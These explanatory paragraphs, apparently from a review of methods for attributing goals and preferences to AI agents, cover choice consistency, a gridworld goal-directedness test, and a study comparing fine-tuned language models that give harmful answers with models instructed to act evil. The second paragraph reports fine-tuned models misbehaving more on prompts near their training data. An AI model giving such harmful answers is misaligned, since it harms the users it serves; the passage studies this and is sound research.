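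It is more reasonable to say that an agent has preferences if its choices are consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and used the scores to predict the agent's choices between held-out pairs. In about 90% of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. But an agent with no representation of a goal could be just as consistent if some shapes and colours triggered movement more strongly than others.

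Li and colleagues compared their fine-tuned language models with ordinary ones that they had instructed to act evil. Both gave harmful answers, but only the fine-tuned models consistently behaved worse on prompts closer to the training data. The average correlation was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. Saying that a model has an evil character and wants to do harm might describe a few answers from either kind, but it would poorly predict where the fine-tuned models misbehave.

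Langosco and colleagues define behaviour as goal-directed if a mixture of goal-seeking agents predicts it better than a mixture of simple rules linking observations to actions. In a 20-by-20 grid, this test correctly distinguished an agent that competently went to the wrong square from one that got lost. The calculation requires a prior probability for every possible goal, and they gave each square the same one. That works for a few hundred squares, but they acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.
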